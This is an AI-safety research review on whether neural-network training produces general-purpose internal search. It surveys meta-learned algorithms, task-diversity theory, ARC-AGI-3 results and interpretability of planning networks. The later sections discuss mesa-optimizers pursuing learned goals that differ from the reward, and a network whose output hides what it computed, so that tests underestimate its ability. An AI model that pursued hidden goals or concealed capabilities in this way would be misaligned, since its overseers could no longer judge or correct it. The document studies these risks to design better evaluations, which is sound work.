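In two cases, much of the generality of the language model's algorithms came from the human design it started from. For one component of PPO, the model's versions did worst on the training tasks but best on new ones, which Goldie and colleagues attribute to their similarity to the original PPO. For OPEN, a learned optimizer for reinforcement learning, the model started from Adam and produced something very close to it. The result transferred better than the neural version but needed a learning rate tuned for each task.

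When the language model started from plain gradient descent instead, it made poor use of OPEN's many inputs, and its optimizers failed badly. Fitted formulas failed too, so only neural networks worked well there. Copying a neural rule into a second network sometimes helped. For the learned policy gradient, it raised average scores when the rule moved from grid worlds to simplified Atari games, though the results varied widely. Goldie and colleagues meta-trained each algorithm only once, and newer language models may handle many inputs better.

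*RLDISCOVER* (2026) used language models to evolve algorithms and reports improvements on all 26 of its tasks. On 17 of them, the median gain over SAC, a standard hand-designed algorithm, was 39.8%. These gains show that the search can improve an algorithm for a given task, but not that it can find one rule that works on tasks outside the search.

### How much of the transfer comes from the rule?

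Kirsch points out in his thesis that MetaGenRL and similar systems still rely on hand-designed parts, such as backpropagation, that meta-training cannot change. In an unfamiliar Atari game, the learned rule determines which of the agent's outputs should change, and backpropagation computes the changes to thousands or millions of weights needed to produce this. The agent's network can therefore learn to interpret new images even though the rule never takes them as input.

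However, gradient descent alone is not enough. Gaspard also trained agents using the rule's random starting weights, before meta-training, with the same gradients and optimizer. These agents scored about the same as random play on the generated games. Meta-training therefore supplied something necessary, but hand-designed rules can supply it too, since PPO scored 1894 on Hopper.

A fair comparison of update rules requires the same agent network and optimizer for every rule. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) keeps both fixed and lets its search change only the learning logic. Many of the comparisons above don't keep them fixed, so their results mix the effect of the rule with the effects of the network and optimizer.

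In slides from 2023, Kirsch and colleagues labelled methods like MetaGenRL "good generalization" and in-context agents "difficult generalization". The results support those labels, but MetaGenRL trained a new policy for a million steps on Hopper, whereas an in-context agent often has only a few episodes to adapt. The transfer of an update rule is therefore evidence that training can produce one widely useful component of a learner, but much weaker evidence that it can produce a complete learner that explores, interprets new observations and improves without gradient descent.

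## Would a wider range of training tasks produce general learned search?

DiscoRL improved as its meta-training covered more environments, and several other systems transferred better when trained on more tasks. The systems that failed on new tasks may have done so only because their training was too narrow. If so, training on a wide enough range of tasks might produce a procedure that can learn or search on almost any task.

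### Why many tasks can favour one procedure

GPICL began to learn generally when trained on about 8,192 tasks, perhaps because storing so many separate solutions had become harder than learning one procedure. Suppose each stored solution takes 1,000 bits, a general procedure takes 200,000 bits, and the network has room for a million bits. Storing separate solutions takes less room than the general procedure when there are fewer than 200 tasks, but the network cannot hold more than 1,000 solutions.

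Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned this idea into a model that predicts a transformer's behaviour throughout training. In one experiment, each task was an urn of coloured balls. They chose a fixed number of urns at random and drew each training sequence from one of them. A transformer could predict the next ball's colour by working out which training urn the sequence came from, or by counting the colours so far.

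Suppose there were only two training urns, one with 20% red balls and the other with 70%, and the rest of the balls were blue. In a new sequence, nine of the first ten balls are red. A predictor that considers only those two urns gives the next ball a 70% chance of being red. A predictor that counts the balls drawn so far, plus one imaginary ball of each colour, gives it about an 83% chance.

Memorizing the urns gives better predictions on the training tasks, but it is more complex, and more urns make it more complex still. In outline, the model of Wurgaft and colleagues weighs these against each other:

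$$\log\frac{P(\text{memorize})}{P(\text{generalize})} \approx \text{gain in fit so far} - \text{extra complexity}.$$

The gain in fit builds up during training, while the extra complexity stays the same. This explains two of their results. With the same amount of training, transformers given more urns counted instead of memorizing. With an intermediate number of urns, transformers counted at first but switched to memorizing after longer training. The time before this switch grew faster than the number of urns.

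"More scale" can mean at least three things: more tasks from the same source, more varied tasks, or more computation on each task. Wurgaft and colleagues' transformers became less general when they trained for longer on a fixed set of tasks. Training on more tasks made them more general, but only to other tasks from the same source, which in this case included every possible urn.

Adding more training tasks may not help if they all come from a narrow range. Goddard and colleagues trained transformers on functions drawn from a cap of a sphere. When the cap was small, adding more functions never produced a transformer that worked on the opposite side of the sphere, but widening the cap to about 120 degrees did. Learned optimizers show a similar pattern. VeLO was trained on an enormous number of tasks but became unreliable on models much larger than those it had trained on. Celo2 was trained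 on only four tasks, but they were randomly rescaled, which varied the property that often makes optimizers diverge.

Variety can also make training faster. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* shows in theory and in experiments with GPT-2-style transformers that a network trained on diverse tasks first learns what the tasks have in common and then learns their differences much faster.

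### What many related tasks can guarantee

Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, worked out when experience with some tasks will help with others. In his theory, tasks come at random from a distribution $Q$, which he calls the environment. A learner sees $n$ tasks, with some examples of each, and chooses a set of candidate functions $H$ to use on later tasks. For handwriting, $H$ might contain only functions that ignore small rotations, since that suits every letter. The quality of $H$ is the average error of its best candidate on a new task $P$:

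$$\mathrm{er}_Q(H) = \mathbb{E}_{P \sim Q}\left[\min_{h \in H}\, \mathrm{er}_P(h)\right].$$

Baxter proved that with enough training tasks, and enough examples of each, this average is very unlikely to be much higher than the average on those tasks. With a well-chosen $H$, the learner also needs fewer examples of a new task, because it has fewer candidates to choose between.

Learning many tasks together reduces the number of examples needed for each training task too. When tasks share a set of neural-network features, the number needed per task scales roughly as $a + b/n$, where $n$ is the number of tasks, $a$ is the number of examples needed if the right features are already known, and $b$ measures the complexity of the possible features. If $a$ is 10 and $b$ is 1,000, a single task needs about 1,010 examples, but each of 100 tasks learned together needs about 20. In an experiment Baxter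 describes, a measure of similarity learned from 400 Japanese characters also worked for 2,600 others.

These results hold for any distribution of tasks, so they support the case for scale. But they apply only to new tasks from the same distribution, which is the smallest of the four grades of shift. A kind of task that never occurs in $Q$ has no effect on $\mathrm{er}_Q(H)$, so $H$ may contain nothing useful for it. Training on a million tasks from $Q$ instead of a thousand gives more confidence about new tasks from $Q$, but not about tasks outside it.

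The guarantee also covers only the average error across tasks, so, as Baxter points out, results on some tasks could still be very bad. If the average error is 2%, up to 4% of tasks could have an error of 50%. Even in the easiest case, the theorem requires about 130,000 training tasks to ensure with 95% confidence that the average error on new tasks is at most ten percentage points above the average error on the training tasks. Bounds of this kind are usually very conservative, so far fewer tasks may be enough in practice.

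### Training on random programs

If a guarantee covers only the training distribution, researchers could try to include everything in that distribution. The outputs of random programs come close, because any pattern that a computer can produce is the output of some program.

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor for such data. It averages the predictions of every program whose output matches the data so far, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. After 0101010101, for instance, the short program that repeats "01" has much more weight than longer programs that stop repeating it. If the shortest program for a sequence has $N$ bits, the predictor makes fewer than $N$ mistakes and then predicts perfectly. No computer can run this method exactly, because there are infinitely many programs and some run forever.

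Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, trained networks to approximate Solomonoff's predictor. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict the output one symbol at a time. Each network saw 64 million sequences of up to 256 symbols. They proved that a network trained this way would approach Solomonoff's predictor if it were large enough, training worked perfectly, and the limits on data, program length and running time were gradually removed.

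Larger networks predicted the outputs of random programs better. Grau-Moya and colleagues also tested whether this training transferred to 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Transformers trained only on random programs did better than random guessing, but the researchers describe the gain in accuracy as small. Some of what the networks learned was therefore useful on other tasks, but they were far from universal predictors.

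One likely reason is that random programs seldom do anything that people care about. A program could print the works of Shakespeare, but random sampling would almost never find it. Grau-Moya and colleagues increased the share of interesting programs 137-fold by changing how they sampled instructions, and they proved that such changes need not exclude any pattern. The transformers they trained directly on the algorithmic tasks also failed on sequences four times as long as those in training.

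A network that has learned the training distribution almost perfectly can also fail in rare environments. Suppose a certain opening occurs in one training sequence in a million, and the network predicts the next 1,000 binary digits no better than a coin toss. This adds at most 0.001 bits to the average training loss per sequence, so training would do little to correct it. But in an environment that always produces this opening, the network's predictions would be useless for the next 1,000 steps.

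Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, made this argument exact. Let $\eta$ be the amount by which a network's average loss exceeds the ideal predictor's, and let $w$ be the probability of some environment in training. The network's extra squared error in that environment, added up over all its predictions, can be as large as roughly

$$\frac{\eta}{w}.$$

For random programs, $w$ is roughly $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length of the environment's shortest program, so each extra bit of length doubles the possible extra error in that environment. But averaged over the training distribution, the extra error is at most about $0.7\eta$. A learner can therefore have an excellent average score and still fail seriously in rare environments. The theorem shows only that such failures are possible, not that trained networks usually have them.

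Li and Teng also prove a bound for test distributions that differ from the training distribution. If no environment is more than $C$ times as common in testing as in training, the average extra error is at most on the order of $\log C + C\eta$. Designers can therefore improve the guarantee for an important family of tasks by giving it a larger share of the training data. Raising that share from one in a million to 1% makes the $C\eta$ term 10,000 times smaller, provided the network learns the new mixture equally well. But if a family was absent from training, no value of $C$ is large enough, and the bound gives no guarantee, as in Baxter's theory.

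### Networks that copy search algorithms

Unlike a predictor, a black-box search algorithm chooses what to try next. It proposes a candidate, receives a score, and uses the scores so far to pick another. Such algorithms are often used for hyperparameter optimization, the search for good training settings, such as the learning rate. A network that could do this for any set of possible settings would be close to the general-purpose search that johnswentworth describes, since both the possible solutions and their scores are inputs.

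OptFormer, a transformer from 2022, learned to imitate existing search algorithms from records of their runs, but some of its training data were private. Klein, Rakotoarison and colleagues (2026) built a public dataset for the same purpose in *An Open-Source Training Dataset for Foundation Models for Hyperparameter Optimization*. They ran each of six algorithms 30 times on each of 3,095 tasks, for 557,100 runs of 100 trials each. The tasks had 102 search spaces, which are sets of settings and their permitted ranges.

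Each record names the algorithm, describes the search space, and lists the candidates and their scores. As in algorithm distillation, a transformer learns to predict what comes next. At test time, changing the name at the start of the record makes it imitate a different algorithm. Klein and colleagues compared the imitations with the originals on several kinds of new problem:

| Test | Match between imitation and original |
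|---|---|
| New tasks in familiar search spaces | Often close |
| New search space from TabRepo, a collection of results on tables of data | Often close |
| New mathematical functions, each with its own search space | Weaker |
| New family of tasks: settings for DeepAR, a forecasting model | Looser, but final results were similar |

The network imitated the original algorithms' choices as well as their final scores. When Klein and colleagues gave the network and an original algorithm the same 40 earlier trials, the two chose settings with similar frequencies, and the similarity increased during training. The network could imitate random search and CQR, a much more selective algorithm, so it had not simply learned to search the same way on every problem.

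The success on TabRepo is less impressive than it sounds because, although the search space was new, the training data included seven others from TabRepo. The mathematical functions were a harder test because they differed more from one another. Klein and colleagues also rescaled the scores in each run to numbers from 0 to 999, so the network didn't have to learn to handle scores of different sizes.

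The dataset was less varied than its number of tasks and search spaces suggests. Two collections supplied 91.4% of the tasks, and 46 of the 102 search spaces were versions of two others with some settings fixed. Using ten times as much computation lowered the network's prediction loss by less than 4%. Klein and colleagues suspect the gain was small partly because the data were repetitive.

These networks can't be expected to search better than the algorithms they copy, which are themselves specialized. CQR, for example, does well at choosing settings for machine learning but poorly on continuous mathematical functions. The experiment shows that a network can apply familiar search methods to somewhat unfamiliar problems, but it does not test whether training on results instead of imitation would produce a more general method.

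### Language models in unfamiliar games

Large language models have had much wider training than any of these systems. Grau-Moya and colleagues also point out that people wrote the books, code and conversations in the training data, so the data suit the tasks people want done better than random programs do. If variety produces general learning, language models should show it most clearly.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests this with turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player must explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. People can solve all the games. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games used for official scores are private and deliberately differ from the public examples.

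Scores rose quickly. The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. An adapted setup also keeps the model's earlier reasoning and compresses long histories. The scores for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the standard scores for November come from Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
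|---|---|---|---|
| March | Frontier models at launch | Under 1% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | |

A results table from ARC Prize also lists 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The table does not include the setup, but Fable's higher score presumably comes from an adapted setup.

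GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. It wrote the rules of each game in its own shorthand, which it used to track the game and plan. This looks much more like learning a new environment than matching it to a stored one.

The effect of memory supports the same conclusion. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that keeping earlier reasoning and compressing long histories helped GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model. With these changes, it completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. A model that already knew how to win would depend less on a record of what it had tried, although even a familiar game requires some memory of the current position.

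The setup affected GPT-6 Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. On the standard setup, the score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. Total cost fell from about $48,000 to $26,000 because the model needed fewer actions. On the adapted setup, effort made little difference. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports a score of 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none. More computation per task therefore helped mainly when the model kept losing track of its experience.

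It is harder to tell how new the games were to the models. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports near-perfect results for agents on the 25 public games, but warns that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were released after the games. The models may have seen the games in training and could recognize them even without their names. This is unlikely to explain the official scores, which come from private games, though testing a model through an outside company's servers carries a small risk of leaks.

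Training on similar games is a more serious possibility. After March 2026, any developer could study the public games and generate thousands more in the same style. The private games differ from the public ones, but nobody outside the companies knows how different they are from the games used in training. In terms of the four grades of shift, a private game is probably a new family in a familiar format. If a developer's own games covered the same mechanics, it might be only a new draw.

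A high score on one benchmark does not guarantee a high score on a related one. In ARC Prize's table, the smaller model Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, which consists of still visual puzzles, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Being able to solve puzzles from given examples is evidently not enough for ARC-AGI-3's games, where the player must find the evidence. The small model's setup may account for part of the gap, but GPT-5.6 Sol's score only tripled when its setup changed.

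A high score also does not require one of the largest commercial models. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Tufa Labs won the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using a system that can run offline. Its developers knew the format and could design for it, so its score is weaker evidence of generality than the same score from a model that nobody had prepared for such games.

Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist who has long argued that AI needs symbolic models of the world, calls the result impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* but says the key question is how robust the ability is. An obvious test would use games with a new format as well as new rules, and compare models with and without training on puzzle games. The existing scores are strong evidence that large language models can learn unfamiliar rules in context, but they do not show how much of that ability came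 from broad training and how much from practice on similar games.

Success in these games may also not carry over to problems with slower or less certain feedback. A game responds to every action immediately, and its designers have checked that people can win. A researcher must choose which of many possible methods to test in expensive experiments, and a small improvement may be hard to distinguish from noise. On the day the GPT-6 Astra scores came out, Marcus predicted that the model would do best where answers can be verified and would have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

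## What do the failures show about general-purpose search in trained networks?

Many trained learners failed on tasks outside the range of their training. These failures seem to be evidence against the idea that training tends to produce general-purpose search. How strong that evidence is depends on why people expected such search to arise and on what caused the failures.

### Why training might produce search

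Hubinger and colleagues argue that if training strongly favours short descriptions, it might produce a program that finds a path through any maze, even when the training data contain only one. Such a program can be much shorter than directions through a long maze, which must list every turn.

They also argue that varied environments favour search, and they sketch this with a simple model. It measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the number of policies still under consideration. Training has $P$ bits to spend on $N$ situations that each need a different policy. It can spend $f(x)$ of them on building a searcher that supplies $x$ bits in whatever situation arises, and divide the rest among the situations. Each situation then gets

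$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

Suppose $P$ is 10,000 bits and $f(x) = x^2$. With 20 situations, the best choice is $x = 10$, which gives each situation 505 bits, barely more than the 500 it would get without a searcher. With 200 situations, the best choice is $x = 100$. Training then puts all 10,000 bits into the searcher, and each situation gets 100 bits instead of the 50 it would get without one.

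The model assumes that building a searcher takes about the same effort however many situations it must handle, because optimization works in much the same way in all of them. The transfer experiments cast doubt on this. Learned optimizers, for example, needed extra training or hand-designed parts before they worked on a wider range of tasks.

A searcher can't examine every plan, so it also needs shortcuts, and most shortcuts suit only one kind of problem. But johnswentworth argues that there are general methods for producing them. The best understood is relaxation, which means ignoring some of a problem's constraints, solving the easier problem that remains, and using that solution to guide the search on the original problem.

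Suppose a driver planning a route ignores the roads when estimating the distance left from each town, and measures a straight line to the destination instead. Town A is 10 km from the start by road and 50 km from the destination in a straight line. Town B is 5 km from the start by road and 70 km from the destination in a straight line. No road is shorter than a straight line, so any route through A is at least 60 km long and any route through B is at least 75 km. Once the driver finds a 70 km route through A, they can skip every route through B.

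This shortcut works for every destination on the map, which johnswentworth considers typical because shortcuts tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. Search can also be recursive. Planning a route from Los Angeles to Seattle can involve planning shorter routes, perhaps through Sacramento, so a planner that accepts any destination is useful even to a network with only one final goal. Training could therefore produce retargetable search without changing the final goal.

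### Is search too expensive?

Short programs can be very slow. One of the simplest ways to sort a pack of cards is to shuffle it until it is in order, but with ten cards this takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average. Vendrov (2022) points out in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* that gradient descent does not select for the shortest program. It adjusts a network that performs a fixed amount of computation, so any computation used to compare plans is unavailable for good rules of thumb. Hubinger and colleagues likewise expect a penalty on running time to discourage learned search.

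Learning to search is also harder for transformers because their layers have separate weights. NicholasKees and janus note that if a search uses the same subroutine ten times in one forward pass, the transformer has to learn it in ten places.

Vendrov acknowledged from the start that search might arise in domains with few regularities, such as random mazes. After johnswentworth's reply, Vendrov called general methods like relaxation a strong argument for learned search and came to think it substantially more likely. But Vendrov thought the argument about search calling on itself applied only to recurrent networks, which reuse their weights. Vendrov also still rejected the compression argument, reasoning that training favours small weights and that a network with small weights need not have a short description.

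The two also use the word "search" differently. Vendrov considers a process more search-like the more candidates it evaluates, while johnswentworth counts any general method of getting from a goal to a plan as search. Someone who solves a hard problem by considering a dozen good ideas is searching in johnswentworth's sense but hardly at all in Vendrov's.

A recent theorem weakens the objection about computation. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, study graphs made of points joined by one-way links. They prove that a transformer with $k$ layers, where $k$ is at least 3, can take account of everything within $1 + 2^{k-3}$ steps when it chooses where to go next. Six layers are enough for 9 steps and ten for 129, provided the network is wide enough to represent the graph. A fixed number of layers therefore doesn't rule out looking far ahead, but the theorem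 doesn't establish that training would find such a network.

### Does it matter whether a network searches?

In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski (2021) distinguishes mesa-search from mesa-control. A mesa-searcher pursues an objective through internal search, such as a planning algorithm. A mesa-controller is any learned system that steers effectively towards an objective, whether by search or by something closer to a thermostat's simple rule.

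There is no sharp line between searching and not searching. To find the $x$ that minimizes $x^2 - 6x$, a program could try many values and keep the best, or set the slope, $2x - 6$, to zero. Both methods give 3. Demski describes a continuum from brute-force search through methods like calculus to lookup tables, and argues that a searcher and a controller are equally concerning if they are equally effective.

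Demski argues that a system can store its goal separately from its knowledge of the world and combine the two without searching. If so, a controller could pursue a wrong goal competently, even if training had no reason to teach it strategies for that goal. Safety researchers should then care less about whether a network compares plans than about whether its skills still work when its goal changes, which they can test without inspecting its internals.

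### Four explanations of the transfer failures

Trained learners could fail on new tasks for at least four reasons, which lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Training produces special-purpose procedures | The network's parts reflect details of its training tasks, and small corrections don't help on other kinds of task |
| The procedure is general, but its inputs left the familiar range | Rescaling the signals restores performance without retraining |
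| The training tasks never rewarded generality | The same architecture transfers further after training on tasks that defeat narrow solutions |
| The systems learn but do not search | Failures come from gathering or interpreting evidence, and shrink once the system has the facts |

The most detailed evidence for special-purpose procedures comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reverse-engineers a recurrent network that learned the game by ordinary reinforcement learning. The network stores its plan in a set of maps of the board. High activity at a square on one of these maps means a box there will move in a particular direction. The weights extend paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and erase paths that run into obstacles. If two paths compete,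 the stronger suppresses the weaker.

Erasing the stored contents of 37 maps that held long-term plans reduced the solve rate by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% for 37 maps that did not. Nobody had programmed the network to plan, so this is good evidence that training can produce search on its own, and Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer. But its parts are specific to Sokoban, and it could not use them to plan in an unrelated task. It has separate maps for pushing boxes up, down, left and right, and its weights respond to the appearance of boxes and targets.

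The same network is also evidence that some failures come from unfamiliar inputs. It had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, where paths are short. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, it could keep longer paths stable and solved a 40 by 40 level. One level is not much evidence, but it suggests that the planning procedure was already adequate for larger boards and that its signals were too weak. VeLO's trouble with long runs was similar, since averaging its gradients helped without retraining. But rescaling large answers into the familiar range did not fix the errors of transformers that fit straight lines, so unfamiliar inputs can't explain every failure.

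Ma and Sojoudi support the third explanation, that the choice of training tasks matters. They prove that gradient-based training can teach a two-layer transformer depth-first search, which follows one branch until it reaches a dead end, then backs up and tries another. Their training data treat all ways of labelling a graph's points alike, so memorizing the labels doesn't help, and the transformer also succeeds on graphs it has not seen. However, the data consist of records of depth-first search, so the network only had to learn a procedure that people had chosen. The new graphs are also the same kind of problem as the training graphs.

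One can blame the training tasks after any failure, so this explanation is testable only if someone states in advance which additional training should be enough. Transformers trained on functions from part of a sphere show how such a test can work. Adding functions from a narrow region did not help them generalize to the far side, but widening the region did.

The fourth explanation, that the systems learn without searching, suits the transformers that fit functions, since least squares doesn't require comparing plans. It may also suit some in-context agents. Without demonstrations, Vintix II fell behind on new tasks for robot hands. Its designers attributed this to weak exploration. But a demonstration contains a solution as well as facts about the task, so this result doesn't show that Vintix II could have planned a solution from the facts alone.

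This explanation does not fit learned optimizers well. They take the gradients of whatever loss the user chooses and produce weights that do well on it. That is search in johnswentworth's sense, even if their small networks never compare candidates. Their failures are therefore evidence about how general a trained search procedure is, although much of that procedure is backpropagation, which people designed by hand.

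### Why failure is weak evidence of safety

A test score usually reflects both an agent's skill and its goal. Hubinger and colleagues' red-seeking agent would score zero in a maze with blue doors whether it went straight to a red object or got lost, though the first outcome is more worrying.

The Sokoban network shows on a small scale how a learned goal can differ from the reward. The game deducts 0.1 points for each step, but the activity in the network's path maps does not reflect this penalty. The network usually takes the shorter of two paths because the shorter one connects a box to its target first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the network take the longer path. The discrepancy is harmless in Sokoban, but the network's good scores did not reveal it.

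A network can also compute the right answer and then output a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the network that proposes moves for the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, without the engine's usual hand-written tree search. They worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In thousands of puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not.

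Most of these puzzles required a sacrifice. The network's look-ahead worked normally, but its later layers increasingly favoured safe moves. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations to counteract this, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way. A tester who looked only at its moves would have underestimated what it could work out, and this fairly simple intervention would have revealed the mistake.

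A system can be dangerous without being general over all tasks. If it could handle unfamiliar problems in software, business and persuasion, its failure to cope with reversed controls in a video game would offer little reassurance. Developers have strong reasons to train on commercially useful tasks, so wide competence is most likely to appear there first.

Limiting a system to task identification would not remove this problem. According to a comment on *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, people may misjudge the abstractions such a system uses to generalize, and so underestimate what it can do. For instance, a system that seems to recognize only particular computer programs might recognize a much broader class of programs that share a weakness.

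### Why success is weak evidence of search

Sokoban networks of the kind described above solve more levels if they get extra time to compute before their first move. Planning could explain the improvement, but so could other mechanisms, so Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of planning inside a network in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They trained probes to read future moves from the network's activations. They then watched plans form, including cases where the network dropped a blocked route for a longer one that worked. Finally, they altered the stored plans and found that the network's behaviour changed accordingly.

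Probes alone would not have been enough, because a probe can detect something that often accompanies its supposed target instead of the target itself. NicholasKees and janus give the example of a probe that seems to detect whether a chess king is safe but actually detects how many pieces are left. Taufeeque and colleagues found a similar problem with earlier Sokoban probes, which drew partly on activity that merely accompanied the plan. Using such probes to redirect the player worked 20.7% of the time, while changing the relevant maps directly worked 53.2% of the time.

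Failing to find search in a network is also inconclusive. Researchers usually look for complete candidate plans, but a network could search over constraints, as a chess player does when looking for threats that any good move must answer. Such a network might never represent a complete plan that a probe could detect.

A network can also transfer better without acquiring a new procedure. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) compares language models trained in different ways on navigation. By the eighth layer, a model trained on foraging had combined its past moves into a self-sufficient record of its position. Models trained on shortest paths kept relying on the list of moves. Further training made one of these models generalize better, but it depended on the list exactly as before.

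### What would a decisive experiment need?

Researchers would have to choose the held-out task families before training and state how each differs from the training tasks. In at least one family, a heuristic that helped in training should be misleading. For example, straight-line distance to the exit is a poor guide in a maze with teleporters. A network that had only learned to use that distance would keep going the wrong way, but one with a general method for generating heuristics should find a better guide. Nathan Helm-Burger suggested a test like this in a comment on johnswentworth's post, arguing that an agent able to generate new heuristics should generalize far better than one that reuses a few.

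Researchers should measure the whole learning curve as well as the final score, and hide or reverse the reward in some runs to check whether the network uses it. They should also record where the agent goes and how efficiently it gets there, so that they don't mistake skilful pursuit of the wrong goal for incompetence.

The system's hand-made parts need controls, as in the comparison between Celo2 and Muon. One control should keep these parts but replace the learned component with a simple hand-written rule. Another should keep the learned component but reset it to its random starting weights.

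Researchers should then inspect what the network does internally on the held-out families as well as on the training tasks. If they can find where the network represents its goal, they can change only that and see whether the same mechanism builds a suitable new plan. They should do this even where the network fails. A sound plan that never reaches the output, or fades before it is complete, would suggest a repairable fault in a fairly general procedure. If no plan forms at all, the procedure is more likely to be special-purpose, though the network may be planning in a form the researchers can't yet recognize.
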